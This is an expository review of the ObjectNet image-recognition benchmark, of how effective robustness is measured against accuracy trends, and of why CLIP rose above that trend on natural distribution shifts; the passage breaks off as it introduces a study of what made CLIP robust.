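# ObjectNet, CLIP and effective robustness: what later gains say about brittle image recognition

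## How ObjectNet was built and what it first showed

ObjectNet is a collection of 50,000 photographs of household objects for testing image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one category from a fixed list. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues at MIT and IBM released it in 2019. They reported in *ObjectNet* that six well-known classifiers, all strong on the field's standard test, were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs than on that test.

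That standard test was ImageNet, a collection of some 14 million pictures, mostly from Flickr and similar sites. Most classifiers of the 2010s used a smaller version with 1,000 object classes, 1.28 million training images and 50,000 test images. A classifier learns from the labelled training images, then guesses the labels of test images it has never seen. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which its first guess is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among its five best guesses.

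ImageNet's training and test images come from the same source, so the test is in-distribution. An out-of-distribution test takes its images from somewhere else. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal definition. For an image X with label Y, a dataset shift occurs when the training pairs follow one distribution, P_train(X, Y), and the test pairs follow a different one, P_test(X, Y). In the simplest case, covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, the photographs of chairs look different, but "chair" still means the same thing. A distribution shift is called natural when it arises in photographs without added noise or other edits. Even a small natural shift can lower accuracy. ImageNetV2 was built by repeating the collection of ImageNet's test images as closely as possible, and every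 model tried on it still lost accuracy. ObjectNet was designed to produce a large shift, of a kind its makers chose.

### The case for controls

Barbu and colleagues criticize computer vision for lacking the controls that most experimental sciences use to stop a subject from reaching the right answer through an accidental correlation. A larger dataset cannot remove a correlation that runs through its whole source, yet the field had relied on size to do the work of controls. Photographs on the web have such correlations because they are pictures that somebody wanted to share. Mayo, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Growing ObjectNet*, give examples: plates appear in kitchens and not in messy bedrooms, chairs rarely lie on their sides, and hardly anyone photographs a plate straight on at eye level. A classifier can learn that a kitchen makes "plate" a good guess. The same shortcut works on the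 test images, so it raises the score without helping the classifier recognize a plate on a bed.

*ObjectNet* addressed this by choosing background, rotation and viewpoint at random, so that none of them would reveal an object's class. In the 2019 NeurIPS reviews, one reviewer declined to call it a better evaluation than ImageNet until somebody showed that its scores were more accurate. The reviewers also pointed out that real-world correlations are often useful, since plates usually are in kitchens. In their reply, the authors agreed that such correlations raise average accuracy, but said that robots, autonomous cars and surveillance systems need high accuracy in unusual situations, which are also the ones developers are least likely to have met. That seems right, but it means that ObjectNet tests only recognition without the usual cues. Its scores do not predict accuracy in an average home,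 where objects are not in random poses.

### Collecting the photographs

The group began with a list of 420 common household objects. It removed 55 for reasons such as difficulty in moving them (beds), risk to workers (fire alarms) and disagreement over what the word meant (armbands). It removed another 52, such as golf clubs, because they were too rare. Of the remaining 313 classes, 113 also occur in ImageNet, and all the comparisons with ImageNet use only those 113.

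The photographers were paid freelancers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, working in their own homes. Each worker saw ten object names and picked one they had available, or asked for ten more. The app offered less common objects more often to keep the class sizes fairly even. It showed no example pictures, because these would have steered people towards typical examples of each object. It then assigned one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of three viewpoints (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations. Because rotations are hard to describe in words, the phone displayed a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, and an animation turned the box from its usual position into the required one. The app then laid the box over the camera picture, and the worker lined the object up with it to within about 20 degrees.

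The group collected 95,824 images from 5,982 workers, checked every one by hand and kept 50,000, or about 160 per class. Many workers who lacked an object had photographed one on a screen. The group removed these pictures, 23% of the total, because models recognise them very easily. It also removed images from centralised work sites (20%), where many people would have used the same backgrounds. Checkers were told to reject an image only for a clear violation, so that they would not filter out images that humans find hard to recognise.

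The randomisation is imperfect. Some objects will not stand on end, so the actual rotations are less even than the assigned ones, and workers sometimes held an object in place, so a hand appears in the picture. The photographs also vary in ways that nobody assigned. MIT News' *This object-recognition dataset stumped the world's best computer vision models* (2019) reports that many come from outside the United States, and in some of these the ripe oranges are green.

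ObjectNet has no training set, which removes the subtle resemblance between training and test images that large models can exploit. Nobody may adjust a model's parameters on its images. This rules out fine-tuning, the common practice of training an already trained model further on examples of a new task. Every image also has a thin red border, which testers remove just before giving the image to the model. Training sets scraped from the web can include test images by accident, and the border makes such leaks recognisable. The border was specified as one pixel wide, but it is two pixels wide in the published files, according to Hugging Face's *ObjectNet* page, which offers a copy for download.

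### The first results

Barbu and colleagues tested six models trained on ImageNet: AlexNet (2012), VGG-19 (2014), ResNet-152 (2016), Inception-v4 (2017), and NASNet-A and PNASNet-5L (both 2018). On the classes the two datasets share, all six scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, in both top-1 and top-5 accuracy. MIT News reported a fall from a high of 97% on ImageNet to between 50 and 55% on ObjectNet. The newer models did better than the older ones on both datasets, but the gap stayed about the same. In their reply to the reviewers, Barbu and colleagues said that each point gained on ImageNet came with a one-point gain on ObjectNet. Six models are few to support that claim, and *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) later examined the pattern across 204.

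Each photograph comes with a record of its background room, viewpoint and rotation, so the authors could look for the cause of the drop in accuracy. For ResNet-152, they ranked the conditions within each class by accuracy and averaged over the classes. The gap between the best and worst conditions was 15 points for background, 15 for viewpoint and 20 for rotation. When they kept only the favourable conditions, accuracy returned most of the way to its ImageNet level. One reviewer identified this as the crucial experiment because it is evidence against other explanations, such as poor lighting.

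These gaps are good evidence that the three properties matter, but weaker evidence of how much. Ranking conditions after seeing the results produces some gap even for a property with no effect, because one of the four backgrounds will come out ahead by chance. With 160 images per class, each background has about 40, and at 30% accuracy the standard error on 40 images is about seven points. The three gaps also cannot be added together to account for the drop, because each compares the best condition with the worst, while the overall score is an average over all conditions. Accuracy varied more between classes than across any of the three properties. ResNet-152 got 60 to 80% of plungers, safety pins and drills right, but under 5% of French presses, pitchers and plates.

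Barbu and colleagues then broke their own rule against training on ObjectNet, once, to see whether doing so would fix the problem. ResNet-152 began at 29% top-1 accuracy on the 113 shared classes. Training on eight images per class raised this to 39%, sixteen to 45%, and 64, half of the dataset, to 50%. With 64 images per class across all 313 classes, accuracy was only 31%. By contrast, an earlier survey had found that eight images per class raised accuracy by about 37 points on eleven other datasets. Barbu and colleagues concluded that ObjectNet's controls make it difficult and that a model cannot simply learn the look of the new images. In their reply to the reviewers they went further, writing that "data alone will not fix these problems".

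The experiment is limited evidence. The authors retrained only the last layer of the network, which uses visual features to choose a label. If those features change whenever a chair tips over, a new last layer can do little to correct for it. The retraining also used only 64 images for each of 113 classes, or about 7,200 photographs, while the network had learned its features from 1.28 million. The result shows that a small amount of late training does not repair an ImageNet model. The experiment did not test what a much larger and more varied first round of training would do.

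People find ObjectNet's photographs easy to recognize. In a preliminary test, seven annotators named the objects in ObjectNet scenes in their own words and were right about 95% of the time. Their consistent errors involved unusual specimens or viewpoints that hid nearly all of the object. Seven people is a small sample, and naming what is in a scene differs from choosing one of 1,000 labels, but a larger study by several of the same researchers supports the figure. *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) cropped images from ImageNet and ObjectNet to the object and asked people to choose among 50 class names. With ten seconds to view each image, laboratory subjects were nearly 100% accurate, and online workers scored about ten points lower. Human scores hardly differed between ImageNet and ObjectNet, so models' difficulty with ObjectNet is not explained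 by the objects being hard to see.

### Whole scenes or single objects

Ali Borji, a vision researcher, raised the main objection within months. In *ObjectNet Dataset*, Borji (2020) argued that the 2019 test had set recognisers a task meant for detectors, which find and label each of several objects in a scene. Barbu and colleagues call their six models "object detectors", but all six are recognisers, which give one label to the whole picture. They learned to do this from ImageNet images, which often show a single object close up. If a photograph shows a banana on a crowded worktop and the model labels something else on it, the mistake has little to do with rotation or viewpoint.

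To find out how much this mattered, Borji drew a box by hand around the named object in all 18,574 images of the shared classes and ran six models on the boxes alone, including three from the original test (AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152). In Borji's own code, accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher on the boxes than on the full pictures, and for bananas it rose from 26.88% to 70.3%. But that code gave lower scores on the full pictures than Barbu and colleagues had published, perhaps because it prepared the images differently, and their code was not yet available. Measured against the published scores, cropping to the boxes recovered 10 to 15 points, which leaves 25 to 35 of the original drop. Borji also calculated a best case, in which adding 30 points to the highest published results still leaves a gap of at least 15 points. Borji agreed that deep models "suffer drastically" on ObjectNet by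 either estimate, and the fuller version of the analysis, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), keeps that conclusion.

Researchers disagree, without much evidence, about how cluttered the photographs are. Barbu and colleagues describe the objects as central, rarely hidden, and often on fairly clear backgrounds. Borji thought the scenes were busier than ImageNet's but had not measured this. Djolonga and colleagues lean towards Borji's view. They argue that when several objects are in view, the correct label may be unclear, in which case P(Y|X) has changed as well as P(X) and the shift is more than a covariate shift. Borji also found some clearly wrong labels while drawing the boxes, and some classes are nearly indistinguishable, such as bath towel, "full sized towel" and dishrag.

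Another problem with Borji's comparison is that it sets cropped ObjectNet images against uncropped ImageNet ones, and cropping helps on ImageNet too. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tried 324 ways of zooming and cropping each image in both collections and counted a model as correct if any of them led to the right label. ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-152, rose from 75.8% to 96.8% on ImageNet and from 36.2% to 76.8% on ObjectNet. The gap shrank from about 40 points to 20, though this generous scoring rule inflates every model's accuracy. Framing explains a good part of the 2019 result, perhaps half, and the rest has to do with the objects and how they are positioned.

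### More data or a different design

Barbu and colleagues wrote in 2019 that "more data improves results but the benefits eventually saturate." They suspected that the next large gain would come from changes to the network's internal design, or architecture, that directly addressed viewpoint, rotation and background. Co-author Dan Gutfreund of IBM told MIT News that models at the time had no built-in concept of objects as three-dimensional things that can be turned around and moved to another room. Boris Katz of MIT said that huge amounts of data bring diminishing returns, since no dataset can show every object from every angle.

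The first evidence against the forecast soon came from a Google project that trained networks on far larger collections than ImageNet's 1.28 million images before adapting them to ImageNet's classes. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports 80.0% top-5 accuracy on ObjectNet's shared classes, almost 25 points above the previous best. The networks were much larger ResNets, from the same family as the one that had scored 29% top-1 in the original test, and had no special way of handling rotation or viewpoint. Network size and data had to grow together, because a small network gained little from the largest collection and could even do worse. Djolonga and colleagues found the same tendency on several shifted tests, where training a large network on 13 million images instead of one million, for ten times as many steps, cut its errors by 20 to 30%. Barbu and colleagues may still have been right that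 returns diminish eventually, but in 2019 the field was nowhere near that point. By 2022 Mayo and colleagues, including three of ObjectNet's makers, were saying that CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on images paired with text, had significantly reduced the drop in accuracy, though much of the dataset remained unsolved.

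## How robustness is measured against the accuracy trend

A model may score higher on ObjectNet because it is better at recognizing objects in unusual positions, such as chairs on their sides, or only because it is better at classifying images in general. The steady gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet scores in 2019 suggests that the newer models were only better in general.

Taori, Dave and colleagues illustrate the problem in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* with two invented models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted one, while Model B scores 90% and 76%. Ranking them by the shifted test alone puts B first, even though B loses 14 points to the shift and A loses five. The size of the drop can also mislead, because a model that guesses at random loses nothing when the images change, and the usual drop among ordinary classifiers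 depends on their standard accuracy. A fair measure therefore has to compare a model with others of the same standard accuracy.

### Effective and relative robustness

The comparison group consists of standard models, meaning those trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet and without any technique aimed at robustness. Taori and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on the standard test, acc₁, against its accuracy on the shifted test, acc₂, and fitted a line, the baseline trend. Write β(x) for the shifted accuracy that this line gives for a standard accuracy of x. The effective robustness of a model f is then

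ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

A model on the line has ρ = 0, however accurate it is. A model with ρ = 5 points correctly classifies five more images per hundred than its ImageNet score predicts.

The trend is straight only after the accuracies are rescaled. Accuracy cannot pass 100%, and the last few points are the hardest to gain, so a straight line fits raw percentages badly near the top. The researchers therefore converted each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p/(1−p)), fitted the line to the logits and converted the result back to percentages. A rise from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the logit, while a rise from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, adds 0.70. They chose the logit empirically, because it gave the best fits.

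Effective robustness has a loophole. A technique can lift a model above the line by lowering its standard accuracy a lot and its shifted accuracy a little, which helps nobody. The authors closed it with a companion measure, relative robustness. If f′ is the model that results from applying a technique to f, then

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

A useful technique should make both effective robustness (ρ) and relative robustness (τ) positive. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from images altered slightly to fool it, can make ρ positive but τ negative. On a test made from video frames, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 had an average effective robustness of 4.3 points. Their average relative robustness was −8.5 points, so an ordinary ResNet-50 would have done better on the shifted frames.

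Both accuracies must also refer to the same task, and the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet may be easier or harder for a model than the rest of ImageNet. The ObjectNet comparison therefore uses ImageNet accuracy on test images from the shared classes only, and restricts each model's predictions on ObjectNet to the same 113 labels. A second set of plots uses accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes to check that the restriction did not skew the conclusions.

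### What 204 models showed

The study covered 204 models and 213 test conditions. Most conditions were artificial alterations such as blur, fog and adversarial noise, but seven were natural shifts. Three of these were ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. The other four came from two collections of video frames, each used once to measure ordinary accuracy and once to measure accuracy on the worst frame among near-identical neighbours.

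On ObjectNet the standard models fell close to a line, with ImageNet accuracy accounting for 95% of the variation in their ObjectNet accuracy on the logit scale (r² = 0.95). The r² was 1.00 for ImageNetV2 and 0.83 for the noisier of the video collections. Barbu and colleagues had inferred from six models that ImageNet gains carry over to ObjectNet, and this larger sample supports that inference. The close fit also means that seven or eight years of new architectures, from AlexNet to EfficientNet, had improved accuracy on both datasets without raising ObjectNet accuracy much above what the line predicts.

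Techniques meant to improve robustness did little better. The study included 86 models that used them, through adversarial training, distorted training images or changes to the network's layers, among other methods, and few gained anything on natural shifts. DeepAugment, which uses a second network to distort training images, gave 10 to 11 points of effective robustness on a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, but none on ObjectNet or ImageNetV2. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness to artificial image corruptions had almost no correlation with effective robustness on ObjectNet, and for adversarial attacks the correlation was slightly negative.

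Only more training data helped on several natural shifts, and it helped unevenly. The authors plot the ObjectNet values of ρ without listing them. Among variants of ResNet-50, only those trained on more data were consistently positive on both measures across the plain dataset shifts, ObjectNet included, and the effect was small. The exact figures they print are for ImageNetV2:

| Model and extra training data | ρ on ImageNetV2, in points |
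|---|---|
| ResNet-152, 11,000 ImageNet classes | 2.1 |
| ResNeXt, 1 billion Instagram images | 1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), 300 million Google images | 1.1 |
| ResNet-101, the same 300 million Google images | −0.2 |
| Five Big Transfer networks, full ImageNet collection | −0.3 to −1.4 |

These numbers do not carry over to ObjectNet, because ImageNetV2 is a far milder shift. The NoisyStudent model was expected to drop 8.6 points and actually dropped 7.5, so there was little accuracy to recover. Big Transfer networks had set a raw ObjectNet record, but the last row shows their smaller-data versions slightly below the trend. A large raw gain on one test is therefore compatible with a negative ρ on another.

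To test why extra data might help one model and not another, the researchers trained networks on a half, a quarter and so on down to a thirty-second of ImageNet, and separately on 500, 250 and 125 of its classes. Accuracy fell each time, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change. More images of the same kind therefore move a model along the trend line, and moving off it seems to require images of a different kind. However, the researchers caution that all their subsets were smaller than ImageNet, and more data might improve effective robustness only above that size.

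They concluded that even a thousand times more data was "far from closing the accuracy gaps", and that robustness on real images would probably need both new algorithmic ideas and a better understanding of training data. Barbu and colleagues had made much the same forecast a year earlier. The evidence for this forecast was good but limited to 30 models and a handful of data sources.

### How widely the line holds

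To test whether ImageNet was a special case, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021, *Accuracy on the Line*) looked for the same regularity elsewhere, using more than 3,000 trained models and about 100,000 evaluations. The models ranged from modern networks to old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by finding the most similar training images. They used the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a position on the normal curve and is closely related to the logit.

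| Training images | Shifted test | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures, ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the collection | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same classes, pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
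| Rendered household objects (task: find the pose) | New surface textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| Wildlife cameras, pre-trained models | Cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

The paper's ImageNet testbed includes ObjectNet, but its main table of fits does not, and the paper credits the 2020 study with that trend. Changing a network's size, stopping its training early or giving it as little as 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images only moved it along the line.

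Older theory gave no reason to expect such a regular trend. Its guarantees have the form |acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′), where acc is the accuracy of model f, D and D′ are the training and test distributions, and d is a distance between them. When the distance is large, the bound allows almost any accuracy on D′, so two models with the same accuracy on the standard test could have very different accuracies on the shifted one.

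On some shifts, a model's accuracy on familiar data is a poor predictor of its accuracy on the shifted test. Camelyon17 tests whether models can spot breast cancer in tissue images from a hospital that contributed no training images. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. The scatter remained after averaging each model over ten training runs. Miller and colleagues suspect that many images from the same slide resemble one another, so the test contains fewer independent cases than it appears to. The linear relationship was also weak for CIFAR-10 images with added random noise, with an R² of only 0.44.

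ImageNet-A's makers kept only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, and the plot of ImageNet-A accuracy against ImageNet accuracy bends sharply at that model's ImageNet score. Weaker models score near chance, while above the bend each additional point on ImageNet brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Rapid gains on such a test reflect how its makers chose the images more than they reflect robustness. ObjectNet's trend is easier to interpret because its photographs were not selected to fool a particular model.

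### Why accuracies fall on a line

Miller and colleagues derive the line from a simple model with two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. An image is a list x of d numbers, scattered around μ if y = +1 and around −μ if y = −1, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. A linear classifier has a list of weights θ and answers with the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1.28) is 90%.

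The shift moves the centre to μ′ = αμ + bΔ and the spread to γσ. (The paper writes β for b, which here would clash with the baseline.) A value of α below 1 weakens the useful signal, a value of γ above 1 adds scatter, and Δ is a displacement of length 1 in a random direction. Putting the new values into the accuracy formula gives

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = (α/γ)·Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + (b/(γσ))·cos(θ, Δ).

The first term is a straight line on the probit scale, with slope α/γ. The second depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the displacement. In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so the cosine is close to zero. Theorem 1 of the paper makes this exact. With probability at least 1 − δ,

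|Φ⁻¹(acc₂) − (α/γ)·Φ⁻¹(acc₁)| ≤ (b/(γσ))·√(2 ln(2/δ)/d).

The authors simulated a case with α = 0.7, b = 0.5, γ = 1 and d = 100,000, so the slope is 0.7. For a classifier with 90% standard accuracy, the probit is 1.28. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.90, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 81.5% under the shift. By the theorem, if σ is 1, the true accuracy is within about 0.1 points of this prediction in 95% of draws. The same line predicts 72.2% for a standard accuracy of 80% and 87.5% for 95%. The drops from standard accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95% are therefore 7.8, 8.5 and 7.5 points, although all three classifiers are equally robust by the measure ρ. On this line, model A from the opening example would have an effective robustness of 2.8 points and model B of −5.5.

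A change that makes a classifier worse can easily produce a positive ρ. Suppose the 90% classifier answers half of all questions by tossing a coin. Its standard accuracy falls to 70% and its accuracy on the shifted data falls to about 65.8%, while the line predicts 64.3% for a standard accuracy of 70%. The classifier has therefore gained 1.4 points of effective robustness, but its relative robustness is close to −16 points because it now does much worse on the shifted data.

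The model assumes Gaussian data and only two classes, unlike ImageNet's photographs, so its numbers illustrate a mechanism and do not estimate anything about ObjectNet. It does make one testable prediction. The linear trend should hold when the shift scales the data's scatter by the same factor in every direction, and should break when the shift changes the scatter's shape. Plain random noise changes that shape, and when the researchers added noise with the same correlations as CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

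### How pre-training can lift a model off the line

The derivation assumes that the weights θ are unrelated to Δ. This is reasonable for a model trained only on the standard images, since they give no information about the direction of the shift. Pre-training on another collection can break the assumption. If that collection contains the kind of variation found in the shifted test, the learned weights may tilt towards Δ, and the cosine is no longer negligible. With the values above and a cosine of 0.3, the second term adds 0.15 to the probit. The classifier still scores 90% on the standard test but reaches 85.2% on the shifted one, 3.7 points above the line. For ObjectNet, such a collection would presumably contain enough images of objects in unusual positions and places, such as overturned chairs and plates on beds.

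Experiments loosely fit this account. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 or on satellite images became more accurate but stayed on the same trend line. On the wildlife photographs, pre-trained networks followed a different line from those trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that ImageNet's varied camera angles prepare a network for wildlife cameras in new positions but help little with satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead. The renditions on which DeepAugment did well are a similar case. Some models trained on huge web collections gained up to 29 points of effective robustness there, but Taori and colleagues warn that those collections may have included drawings and sculptures.

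Robustness also depends on how a model uses its pre-training. ImageNet networks can label CIFAR-10 pictures without any CIFAR-10 training because the classes overlap. When tested this way, known as zero-shot, they followed a separate trend line, closer to equal accuracy on the standard and new images. Part of the usual drop in accuracy on the new images therefore seems to come from training on the standard ones, which ties a model to their peculiarities. The zero-shot networks still lost some accuracy, so the new images were also somewhat harder for them.

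### Later tests of the line

Later research has mostly found that the line is common but not universal. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) review several such studies, including one that found a curve, and then describe conditions that reverse the relation. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which region and label were artificially correlated, and corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that had memorised every training label, including the wrong ones, higher standard accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy. The relation was positive when the labels were clean, and positive but weaker when networks had not fully memorised the wrong labels.

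They argue that a network can fit a wrong label only by using details irrelevant to the class. Each mislabelled image makes the network rely more on such details, so it makes more errors when they change. More data does not fix this, because at a fixed rate of wrong labels a larger dataset contains more of them. In their simplified experiments, larger training sets raised standard accuracy but lowered accuracy under distribution shift. However, corrupting half the labels is extreme, and the close fit on ObjectNet shows that standard ImageNet models are far from this regime.

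Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, are a harder test because they do not share one training set. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), they take 14 of the top 15 places for accuracy on shifted images. The best reaches 0.87, compared with 0.79 for the best model that learned from a large collection without labels or text. That ranking uses raw accuracy, so by itself it cannot separate robustness from general skill. *Robust Onion* (2026) studies detectors that find objects from text descriptions. It reports a roughly linear relation between their zero-shot accuracy on clean images and the share of that accuracy they keep on degraded images. The models also kept their ranking, but the degradation was artificial.

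Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, come closer to ObjectNet's concern with misleading surroundings. They asked 18 vision-language models whether particular objects were present in photographs. Some questions were about random objects, and others were about objects that the scene suggested but that were often absent, such as a remote control in a living room. A model's rank by error on random objects barely predicted its rank by false reports of suggested objects (the correlation was −0.15). When 80% of questions were misleading, the model with the lowest error on a general set of questions had an error rate 12 to 14 points higher than the best of 21 candidates on two photo collections. The gap was only about two points on a third collection, where nearly every model rarely reported suggested objects that were absent.

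The study compares rankings on yes-or-no questions and does not fit a line, so it does not refute the trend on ObjectNet. It does suggest why standard ImageNet models follow that trend so closely. They all learned from the same pictures and probably picked up much the same shortcuts, so removing the shortcuts lowered their accuracy in a similar way. Models with different training data can depend on a scene to very different degrees, so a good score on familiar images is a less reliable sign that they will do well on unfamiliar ones.

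## CLIP's result on ObjectNet and what produced it

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was the first model to rise well above the baseline trend on several natural shifts at once, including ObjectNet. It was trained on far more images than standard ImageNet models, from different sources, and with text instead of class labels. Its ObjectNet score alone cannot show which of these differences mattered.

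### How CLIP learns and labels images

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images from the internet, each with the text found beside it. To cover many subjects, they searched for texts containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, mostly from English Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 image-text pairs for each. They first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption. A model that only had to match each image with its caption learned to recognize ImageNet's classes about twelve times faster, so they chose that task for CLIP.

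CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a text. Both lists, called embeddings, have length 1 and the same number of entries, so their dot product measures how similar they are. Each training step uses a batch of N = 32,768 pairs. For image embedding uᵢ and text embedding vⱼ, the similarity score is sᵢⱼ = κ(uᵢ·vⱼ), where κ is a scale factor that CLIP also learns. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the loss

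L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ ln( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + ln( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ].

The first term is small when each image is closer to its own text than to the other 32,767 texts, and the second is small when each text is closest to its own image. A loss that compares true pairs with false ones in this way is called contrastive.

Zero-shot classification reuses the matching task. The tester puts each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a plate", the text network turns the sentences into embeddings, and CLIP picks the class whose embedding is most similar to the image's. The sentence helps because single-word captions are rare on the web and can be ambiguous. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds. Using the sentence instead of the bare class name added 1.3 points to CLIP's ImageNet accuracy, and averaging over 80 sentences added another 3.5. CLIP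 needs no labelled ImageNet pictures for this, and a tester can change its classes by typing new names.

### The ObjectNet score

Radford and colleagues compared their best CLIP model with the strongest models from the 2020 study of 204 classifiers. All figures are top-1 accuracy in percent.

| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) | 88.3 | 68.5 |
| ResNeXt, pre-trained on Instagram images | 86.4 | 57.8 |
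| CLIP with a linear probe trained on ImageNet | 85.4 | 66.2 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 76.2 | 72.3 |

Zero-shot CLIP was 12.1 points behind the Noisy Student model on ImageNet but 3.8 points ahead on ObjectNet. Based on the baseline trend, Noisy Student should have been ahead on ObjectNet too.

The 3.9-point gap between CLIP's scores on ImageNet (76.2) and ObjectNet (72.3) does not measure how much accuracy CLIP loses to the shift, because the ImageNet score covers 1,000 classes and the ObjectNet score only the 113 shared ones. Choosing among 113 labels is usually easier than choosing among 1,000, and ImageNet's full list includes many similar breeds of dog. Measuring the loss would require CLIP's ImageNet accuracy on the shared classes, which the table does not give.

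Part of CLIP's lead also comes from the class names. Its 72.3% score was measured using the names that ObjectNet's makers gave their objects. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) reports that zero-shot CLIP scores 70.0% with ImageNet's names for the same objects. That is only 1.5 points above the Noisy Student model, which cannot use the better names. CLIP's ability to use them is a real advantage, but it is unrelated to recognizing objects in unusual positions, such as overturned chairs.

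Radford and colleagues' best-known claim about robustness is that zero-shot CLIP shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. This comparison uses matching classes, but it averages over seven shifted datasets. Some of the largest gains came from video frames whose classes were broader than ImageNet's. ImageNet has no class for "person", so testers had to count a standard model as right if it answered "baseball player", "bridegroom" or "scuba diver". CLIP could use the word "person" directly. On that video collection it beat the Noisy Student model by 25 points or more. Of the five datasets on which CLIP beat that model, ObjectNet showed the smallest gain, so the 75% figure is not a result for ObjectNet.

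### What happens when CLIP is trained on ImageNet

A zero-shot model has never been fitted to ImageNet, so it cannot have learned shortcuts that work only there. Radford and colleagues tested whether this explained CLIP's robustness by training a linear probe on ImageNet's labelled images. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses CLIP's features without changing them. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that had taken the field about three years, but ObjectNet accuracy fell from 72.3% to 66.2%.

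Switching to ImageNet's class names accounts for 2.3 points of this 6.1-point fall, since the probe can only answer with the classes it was trained on. The probe itself accounts for the other 3.8 points. Accuracy also fell on sketches and artistic renditions but rose by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, the close repeat of ImageNet. The probe therefore seems to have learned things that help mainly on pictures collected the way ImageNet's were. Radford and colleagues suspected accidental correlations but said they had no confident answer.

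The features did not change, so the loss must come from how the new classifier uses them. The loss also grew with the amount of training data. A probe trained on 16 images per class matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust, and using the whole training set removed most of the remaining robustness advantage. On ObjectNet, the fully trained probe still beat the Instagram model by 8.4 points despite a slightly lower ImageNet score.

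Later fine-tuning methods largely avoid the loss. Wortsman and colleagues first retrained all of CLIP on ImageNet, which raised its ImageNet accuracy to 86.2% but lowered its ObjectNet accuracy to 63.3%. They then averaged each retrained weight with the corresponding original weight. The averaged model scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 71.1% on ObjectNet, compared with 69.1% on ObjectNet for zero-shot CLIP in their own rerun with the same class names. Training on ImageNet therefore doesn't have to reduce robustness if the model stays close enough to what it learned before.

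### Overlap with the training data, and CLIP's own limits

CLIP was trained on 400 million web images, which might have included some of the test pictures. Radford and colleagues checked 35 datasets with a near-duplicate detector. The median overlap was 2.2%, and it rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. ObjectNet had no detected overlap, and could not have had any, because its photographs were newer than CLIP's training data. CLIP therefore could not have memorized ObjectNet's pictures, but it may have trained on pictures of similar objects in similar positions. The researchers also acknowledge that they repeatedly checked scores on full validation sets while developing CLIP, so "zero-shot" does not mean they ignored benchmarks when designing it.

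On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, zero-shot CLIP scored 88%, while a basic classifier working directly on the pixels scored 92.5%. CLIP's researchers searched its training data and found almost no images resembling MNIST's digits. They concluded that CLIP "does little to address the underlying problem of brittle generalization". They thought it avoids the problem by training on so much varied data that most test images resemble something in it, and that MNIST shows how easily this can fail.

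CLIP may do well on ObjectNet because it learned what a chair looks like in general, or because it saw more chairs from unusual angles than ImageNet models did. The two explanations predict the same score on ObjectNet but different results on objects or viewpoints that are rare on the web.

### Which difference made CLIP robust

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their source, the use of text in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and the contrastive loss.

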